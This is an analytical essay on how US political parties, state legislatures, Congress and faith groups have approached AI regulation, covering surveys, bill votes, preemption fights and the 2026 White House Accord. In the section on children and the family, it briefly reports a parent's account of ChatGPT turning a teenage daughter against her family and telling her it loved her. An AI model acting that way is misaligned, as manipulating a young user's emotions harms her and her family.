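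Most of the legislators surveyed (65%) said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly all (96%) supported the "careful management" of AI, though a politician would be unlikely to oppose that. The parties split on some of the more specific questions.

| Position (Jacobson and colleagues) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
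| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to looser oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
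| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has a margin of error of roughly ±18 points. The gaps on formal regulation, weapons and policing are too big to be due to chance. The similar answers on other questions are weaker evidence that the parties agree, because a real difference of ten points could go undetected in a survey this small.

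Most Republicans who rejected formal regulation still wanted some oversight. Just over half preferred a less formal approach, and only 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. The government cannot test frontier models without experts, so this gap is a problem for anyone who wants it to do that testing.

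Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats ranked international bodies higher. The parties ranked academics similarly when the question was about a specific subject. On ethical and social issues, both ranked academics second on average.

### Four partisan triggers

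Why do some AI bills divide the parties while others pass easily? Jacobson and colleagues propose four triggers:

- **The problem.** Legislators may agree that nobody can see how a piece of software reaches its decisions. If the sponsor says the software is racist, they fall back on positions they already hold about race.
- **The policy tool.** A company can tell job applicants that AI is judging them at little cost. Mandatory reports or a new regulator revive old arguments about the size of government.
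- **The stakeholders.** When civil rights groups testify on one side and trade associations on the other, legislators recognise a familiar fight. Academics are less likely to set it off.
- **The policy area.** Insurance, policing and education each have their own committees, lobbyists and history of party conflict, which political scientists call a policy subsystem. An AI bill can inherit all of it.

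AI touches so many policy areas that a bill's sponsor has some choice about which area to place the bill in. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". For instance, someone who wants to restrict facial recognition could present it as a matter of crime, of children's privacy at school or of how government uses technology in general.

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, and the bill required proof that the tools were free of it. One legislator denied that the tools discriminated. A witness for criminal defence lawyers dismissed algorithmic bias as theoretical and said the existing bail system was unfair to the poor.

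The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that, at a minimum, "we need to see inside the black box". After the bill narrowly cleared committee, legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect them, with no exception for trade secrets. The heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

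Chaney had unlikely help from the American Bail Coalition, whose director was central to drafting the bill. The coalition represents companies that insure bail bonds, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Regulation can appeal to Republicans when it protects an established industry from a new technology. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. That example persuaded some sceptics to see the bill as a check on government technology, whatever they thought about bail.

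Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing, by contrast, passed on a party-line vote, even though it only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, with no enforcement. The debate centred on discrimination against protected groups. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified.

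A year later Colorado passed a stricter bill with more Republican support. It stopped police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition technology until the state had worked out rules. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Even the police chiefs' association encouraged a pause. Some legislators who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

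Only the weaker of these two bills split the parties, which is a problem for any simple advice to keep regulation light. Who stood to lose may have mattered more than how strict the bill was, since insurers had an established lobby in the state and Clearview AI did not. But the bills differed in all four respects, so nobody can tell which trigger caused the split. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so their cases would not include any bill that a trigger had killed.

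Illinois's experience suggests that early agreement between the parties can be shallow. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a follow-up bill required companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, but Representative Wheeler, also a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Jacobson and colleagues suggest that agreement like that of 2019 may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak law as a first step and Republicans accept it hoping it will be the last.

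This theory is somewhat encouraging for AI safety advocates. Neither party has a traditional position on AI systems escaping human control, and the danger has no obvious connection to arguments about race or crime. Requirements to report incidents resemble the light rules that both parties accepted in Illinois and Idaho. Republicans would be less likely to accept a new federal agency with the power to block a model's release. Advocates may also face more experienced opponents than Clearview AI, because AI companies and their investors now fund national super PACs.

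### Local officials and the arrival of ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made many more politicians think about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, within about six months of the release (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

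Between 2022 and 2023, support for AI regulation grew faster among Republican local officials than among local officials as a whole. Democrats remained more supportive, but the gap between the parties narrowed, so public attention to AI does not necessarily divide them.

The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, though it is the obvious explanation for such a large, quick shift. Regulation was also still an abstract idea for most of these officials. They had seen few bills, and no president had yet told Republicans that AI rules would let China win.

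### How the states have changed

State legislators now consider far more AI bills than they used to. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, Democrats introduced 173 of the state AI bills it analysed from 2025, Republicans introduced 84, and only three were bipartisan. Republicans hold more than half of state legislative seats, so Democrats introduced roughly two and a half times as many bills per legislator.

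Those numbers measure who introduces bills, which is a poor guide to who will vote for them. Republicans also introduced many bills, often to ban specific harmful uses or to promote the technology. In February 2026, Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reported that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and curb data centers, and that the two parties were working together on both. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation has narrowed since 2022, but their survey and cases end in that year, so they cannot measure how much.

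A small Ohio poll found a partisan disagreement that older surveys could hardly have detected. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous questionnaire that 40 state legislators answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73% wanted regulation at the federal level, compared with 28% of Republicans. The percentages imply about 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, too few to measure the gap precisely, but a 45-point difference is unlikely to be chance alone.

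Trump and many Republicans in Washington want federal law to override the states, but Republican state legislators have reasons to resist that, including an attachment to states' rights and to the power of their own legislature. Overall, 38% of the Ohio legislators were undecided about whether state government should use AI more.

### Two maps of Congress

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, launched in September 2026, rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") in five areas, based on voting records, bill sponsorship and public statements. In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek reports that the party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

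In June, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, had found a partisan divide among much the same politicians. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, its journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and a few independents by whether they were generally positive, critical or mixed about AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

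Both can be right, because a mild but consistent difference between the parties can look small when scores are averaged and large when people are sorted into positive and critical groups. For example, if 70% of Republicans score 3.5 on an issue and the rest score 3, while 60% of Democrats score 2.5 and the rest score 3, the party averages are 3.35 and 2.70, which look close on a five-point scale. But when the same people are sorted by which side of 3 they are on, 70% of Republicans are positive and 60% of Democrats are critical.

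Averages can also hide a split within a party. A party averages 3 if every member scores 3, or if half score 1 and half score 5, but only in the first case could its members easily agree on a bill. Newsweek did find many lawmakers in the middle, and some who crossed traditional party lines.

Newsweek scored every member of Congress, including those who rarely mention AI. If those members tended to get middling scores, they would have pulled both parties' averages towards 3 and made the parties look more alike. NOTUS found enough material to classify only about half of Congress. Politicians who talk about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't, so its results may make the parties look further apart than they are.

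Democrats and Republicans agree about competing with China, but this may not be the kind of agreement that safety advocates want. Members of Congress often cite that competition as a reason to build AI faster. On national security, *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), a news digest, gives average scores of 3.9 for Democrats and 4.4 for Republicans, both near the booster end of the scale.

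Mathur asked members whether they accepted the labels NOTUS gave them, which strengthens its method. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" as a result. One was Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians ignored AI's effects but then sent a statement that also praised its "tremendous innovation". The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member to look more positive about AI. Democrats evidently worry about seeming hostile to technology, so the parties may be a little more divided than Democrats' statements suggest, though those statements may also be accurate.

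Republican lawmakers seem much keener on AI than Republican voters, few of whom told Pew they were more excited than concerned about it. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that "the less government is involved in this, the better". But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation.

In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames Trump's hands-off approach for ending that cooperation. His account is partisan, but it fits the order of events. By September 2026 Congress was under growing pressure to act, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. In 2021 most state legislators likewise wanted to start regulating AI but disagreed about how.

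### A moving target on data centers

The widest gap on Newsweek's scorecard may already be out of date. The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) analysed politicians' public statements and found that Republicans had turned sharply negative about data centers within six months. A score based on a member's whole record would change slowly, because old votes and speeches still count.

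In September, News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) described restrictions on giant data centers as a rare issue with huge support from both parties in Congress. The House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity. Members can vote for that and still want many more data centers, so the parties may agree on who should pay for the power but still disagree about how much to build.

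### Who in Congress talks about catastrophe

A politician's general attitude to AI reveals little about whether they take existential risk seriously. In *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), Zephaniah Roe tried to find out which members of Congress take it seriously, using one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. The first model found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members.

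Roe first looked for members who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Roe found about 20, with no obvious partisan pattern. Those named in the post include ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats.

These members' worries differed by party. Roe describes all but one of the Democrats and Sanders as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, including one "maybe". The other six mainly feared losing a race to China. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", but concluded that the country was in a race and had to see who would win. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore.

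Persuading Republicans that AI will be enormously powerful may make them less willing to slow it down if the alternative is a more powerful China. Twenty-one people are too few to prove a general rule, but the pattern matches how Trump's voters divided when Politico asked them to choose between safety and speed.

Ten months later, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted far more worried members. By its count, 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress, about two-fifths of the Senate and over a quarter of the House, had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Amram used the AI model Claude to grade members' statements, then checked the grades by hand for nearly all senators and less thoroughly for the House.

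The number probably rose during 2026, when the Hugging Face incident occurred and people inside Anthropic issued public warnings. But the increase from 20 to 162 doesn't measure that rise, because Roe was looking for members who expected AGI, while Amram gave credit for concern about catastrophic risk. A senator can fear AI-aided bioweapons without expecting AGI or extinction. Amram's summary also gives no totals by party, so it doesn't show whether Republicans have caught up.

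### What a signature commits a politician to

By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament, from both houses and several parties, had signed a statement organised by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The signatories included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

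The statement notes that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Signing it commits politicians to more than signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which proposed no law. Signatories also publicly endorse the existential-risk argument, which many members of the US Congress have avoided doing.

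Even so, a signature commits them to very little. The statement doesn't specify which systems the law should cover, who should enforce it or what the penalties should be. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour had already promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so its MPs could sign without contradicting their party. Members of the House of Lords, such as Browne and Goldsmith, don't stand for election. The government also controls most of the House of Commons' time, so it can avoid the subject however many backbenchers sign.

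In Britain, politicians from rival parties have signed the same warning about superintelligence. The warning does not settle the questions that divided American state legislators, such as how formal the rules should be and whether government should build its own expertise. Signatories will have to answer those questions when they vote on a bill.

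## How the parties have voted on AI laws

Congress's clearest votes on AI were about whether to preempt state laws, and they came during a fight over a huge budget bill. State legislators have voted directly on safety rules for frontier AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a largely party-line vote of 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). In the official breakdown, Republicans voted 215 to 2 in favor, with one voting "present", and all 212 Democrats who voted were against (House Republican Cloakroom, *Wednesday, May 21st, 2025*, 2025).

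This vote is very weak evidence of members' views on AI, because they were voting on Trump's whole domestic programme, including taxes and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and then said she hadn't known the bill contained the AI moratorium. According to the Washington Examiner, she called it a violation of states' rights and warned that people have "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. The bill would have failed if she had voted no. Democrats' votes are no better as evidence, since all of them opposed the bill again in July, after the moratorium had been removed.

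The Senate had to rewrite the provision because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget by simple majority but excludes measures that are mainly about something else. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for receiving additional federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted the change (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

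State officials of both parties objected to the AI moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement promoting the work of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, lists 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents. It also lists the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

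In a June 27 letter to congressional leaders, the 17 Republican governors (2025) praised the budget bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but said they could not support a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. As examples of state protections, they cited laws against sexually explicit AI images of real people, laws protecting a person's likeness, and a Utah rule that companies must disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control. The governors were defending state power and consumer protection, and some may have had no view on frontier AI.

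The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, as did much of the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

After 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep it.

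A day earlier the moratorium had looked likely to survive. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reached a compromise with Cruz that would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws, including those that protect children and those that protect Tennessee's country musicians from AI imitations. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn said there were problems with the language and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. Cruz then voted to strike it too.

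Cruz had not changed sides. Once a measure is certain to lose, its supporters gain nothing by going on record for it, especially when their own governors oppose it. Opposition from very few Republicans may have decided the matter. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike, four Republicans were enough for a majority. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the public Republican resistance to "a handful" of senators.

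The majority also included senators who wanted different things. One would have accepted a five-year pause with exemptions for children, while another would never let Washington override a state. Cantwell said afterwards that the result would let senators work on a national framework, and Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying for preemption. The vote is therefore good evidence that senators found a bare ten-year ban on state AI laws indefensible in public, but not that 99 of them want states to regulate AI.

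### The second attempt and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* announced another letter of protest on November 26. The signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included the attorneys general of Idaho, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah.

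Those five are the only states whose governors had signed the June letter and whose attorneys general signed this one. The other 12 states from the June letter are missing from this one, including Arkansas, whose governor had led the first protest. Their absence is weak evidence that some Republicans had become less willing to oppose a measure Trump was openly backing, because governors and attorneys general are different officials, often with different ambitions.

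The second attempt to preempt state AI laws, through the defense bill, failed without a recorded vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports fierce opposition from Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in early December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that Republicans were looking at other places. Like the first version, this one offered no federal rules in exchange, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

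On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and it directed Sacks and Kratsios's office to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress (quoted in Toscano and Stone). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order used lawsuits and financial pressure to do part of what Congress had twice declined to do by statute.

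### Votes on frontier AI in three Democratic states

California, New York and Illinois passed the most important state bills on frontier AI. Democrats control all three legislatures and can pass bills without Republican votes.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety protocols and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. Three months later, after heavy lobbying by technology companies, it passed both chambers by only about three to one. Democrats held just over three-quarters of the seats in each, so the final votes were roughly what a party-line vote would produce. But Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic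 speaker of the US House, had also opposed it.

Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, in a chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. Dropping the provisions on shutdown and liability evidently made the bill acceptable to the governor, but the vote is not evidence that it won over many Republicans.

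New York's Republicans behaved differently. Its RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incident reports, passed in June 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted the votes by party:

| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| New York Senate | 37 for, 1 against | 21 for, 0 against |
| New York Assembly | 95 for, 0 against | 24 for, 21 against |

The only senator who voted no was a Democrat. In the Assembly, Republicans split almost evenly. Democrats could have passed the bill without the 45 Republicans who voted for it, which makes those Republicans' support more convincing than votes traded for something else. But they voted six months before Trump's executive order, and before an industry-funded super PAC targeted the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, as a warning to other legislators. Voting for the same bill a year later would have been politically riskier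 for them. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so the bill's passage does not by itself show Republican support.

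Together, the votes in California and New York fit the pattern from 2019 to 2022, when similar state bills sometimes split the parties and sometimes didn't. The strictness of the bills explains little here either, because New York's Republicans supported the RAISE Act, which was tougher than SB 53.

### Utah and Florida

Republicans control the governments of Utah and Florida, so Democrats could neither pass nor block an AI bill there. Republicans in both states disagreed with each other over AI bills.

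Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked for Google, was an early critic of the federal moratorium. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* quotes him as saying that a decade is "a lifetime in technology". In 2026 he sponsored a bill, similar in spirit to the California and New York laws, that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah's legislators in February that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died at the end of the session.

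Florida's Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order. It dealt mostly with everyday harms, such as children's use of chatbots and the use of people's likenesses without consent. The state Senate passed a version, but the House did not take it up. House leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government.

In both states, Republican sponsors found enough support to advance their bills, then met resistance from people who shared Trump's position. Other factors may also have contributed to the bills' failure, such as DeSantis's already poor relationship with Florida's House. The White House could not get preemption through Congress, but it may not need preemption to stop AI bills in states its own party runs.

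### Bills in Congress with sponsors from both parties

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several AI safety measures with sponsors from both parties, but none with enough support to reach a floor vote. The table includes two single-party proposals for comparison.

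| Proposal | Main provisions | Progress by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI and evaluates risks such as loss of control | Introduced; no floor vote |
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Large developers publish safety frameworks; states lose power over AI development for three years | Draft in June, later introduced; no floor vote |
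| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | Powerful models need a "kill switch"; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Introduced; no floor vote |
| Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), Senate | Details not yet public | Under negotiation, with Cruz |
| Blackburn (R), Senate | A broad federal framework that replaces some state laws | Draft; no floor vote |
| Warner (D) and Schatz (D), Senate | A safety board in the Commerce Department sets enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on September 29 |

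A bill can have sponsors from both parties without having both parties' support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have ordered audits of leading AI companies twice a year, but labor unions and consumer advocates objected to its freeze on state laws. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start".

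Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids the fight over state laws. Hawley argued that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that the bill would put "a little more process around it". This was a shrewd way to present a mandate to a Republican White House, but the bill would still legally require companies to do something they now do by choice, and the president had just dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

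Blackburn's later bill shows how misleading the 99-to-1 vote can be. After sinking the moratorium, Blackburn wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full name refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". A March 2026 draft would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI while imposing federal duties on developers. Those duties fit Blackburn's earlier objection, which was to preemption with nothing in return.

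Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. On paper, the draft was stronger than any law a state had enacted. But it would have let the Trump administration, which opposed new regulation, decide which models were unsafe.

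Congressional leaders were in no hurry to regulate AI. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium on development would hand China the lead. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to put off the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The request carried little political risk for Democrats because they did not control the House calendar.

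### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

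The commitments became more definite on December 3, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outside audits are also the central requirement of Illinois's law, but companies that break it risk a penalty rather than the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise.

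Republicans responded to the Accord in different ways. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson praised its "robust internal controls" but did not commit to any legislation. Tillis doubted that one meeting could settle the matter but saw it as a start towards some form of industry certification. Hawley published an article the same day calling for mandatory testing of models before release.

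Democrats demanded a law that day. Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the safety board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

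Cruz objected, so there was no roll call, and nobody knows how many Republicans would have voted for the bill. Warner said every member he had spoken to, from either party, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws.

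The Accord, which Trump and the executives signed, says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Tillis had suggested something similar two weeks earlier. A Republican could therefore support turning the audit promise into law without opposing the president, though probably not before Trump had agreed to it.

### Between the parties, or between Washington and the states?

Preemption has divided the White House from the states more sharply than it has divided the parties. Trump, his advisers and Republican leaders in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and most Republican governors opposed them in 2025. Democrats in Congress also sided with the states, but they would probably have opposed much of Trump's budget whatever it contained. The Republicans who broke with their leaders show that party loyalty did not determine every politician's position.

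Party matters more on the question of whether the law should force AI companies to take safety measures. All three frontier laws come from states that Democrats govern. In Congress, Democrats pressed for enforceable standards on the day of the Accord, while most Republican leaders preferred promises from industry. New York's Republican senators and Hawley are exceptions among Republicans, as are Newsom and Pelosi among Democrats. But the overall pattern fits the 2021 survey, in which Democratic state legislators were much more likely than Republican ones to prefer formal regulation.

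These two divisions could conflict if Congress combines strong federal rules with preemption. Cruz wants any federal standard to address state laws. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard replacing those laws is too weak, which implies that she might accept a strong enough one. In their 2025 letter, the Republican governors complained that Congress would suspend their laws while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations", but they didn't say what they would do if Congress wrote the regulations first.

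## Campaigns aimed at conservatives

AI safety advocates have mostly appealed to conservatives' existing concerns about children, faith, the power of rich elites and competition with China. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, paid for or helped arrange much of this outreach. Some conservatives had criticised AI for years before it began, so opposition to AI on the right is a poor measure of what the campaigns achieved.

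### Children and the family

The Institute for Family Studies makes the family argument at greatest length. Its survey report, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), argues that many AI companies make money in ways most Americans reject. The main example is the AI "companion", a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Toscano and Stone found two such apps that an app store listed as suitable for four-year-olds, one featuring an anime girl in a bikini. A parent who took the survey wrote that ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against the family and told her it loved her.

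Toscano and Stone use this evidence to argue for making companies liable for harm. Liability suits conservatives who distrust regulators, because a family can sue without Congress creating a new agency. It can also cover larger dangers, and in the survey, 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist. But liability works badly for the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot compensate a whole country and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

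When asked what worried them about their children's future, 38% of parents chose AI's effect on job prospects. That put it behind health (51%) and crime (50%), but ahead of the decline of society's morals (33%) and passing on religious practice (26%). Conservative campaigns have emphasised the last two for decades.

Opponents appeal to children too. The survey tested a statement in which the investor Marc Andreessen called the development of AI a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future". Toscano and Stone reply that Americans like the idea of AI helping science but feel no duty to advance it. Even if that is true of public opinion, it doesn't answer Andreessen's claim that slower development would deprive children of benefits.

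### Faith and human dignity

On May 21, 2025, evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signers.

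*Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which appears on a Future of Life Institute website, describes Trump as the world's leader "by Divine Providence". Its signers wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly" and asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They favoured tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", though they proposed no law against building such machines.

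Religious objections to superintelligence can go further than the usual safety argument. A Vatican document from January 2025, which Perrigo quotes, describes substituting a human artifact for God as idolatry. Someone who accepts this might object even to a superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly, while a safety advocate worried only about losing control would not.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to AI in 2026. Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* quotes him as writing that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. This view allows for useful AI but rejects the idea that nobody chooses the course of progress. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic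 policy experts saw the encyclical shaping conversations in Congress and thought it could lead to rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. These experts have an interest in the church's influence, and neither children's safety nor worker protection is about losing control of AI. The pope's message is also not aimed only at the right, since Democrats want to protect workers too.

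Faith groups were more specific about preemption. In June 2025 the coalition Logos & Sofia (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* urged lawmakers to reject any attempt to make broadband access depend on states not regulating AI.

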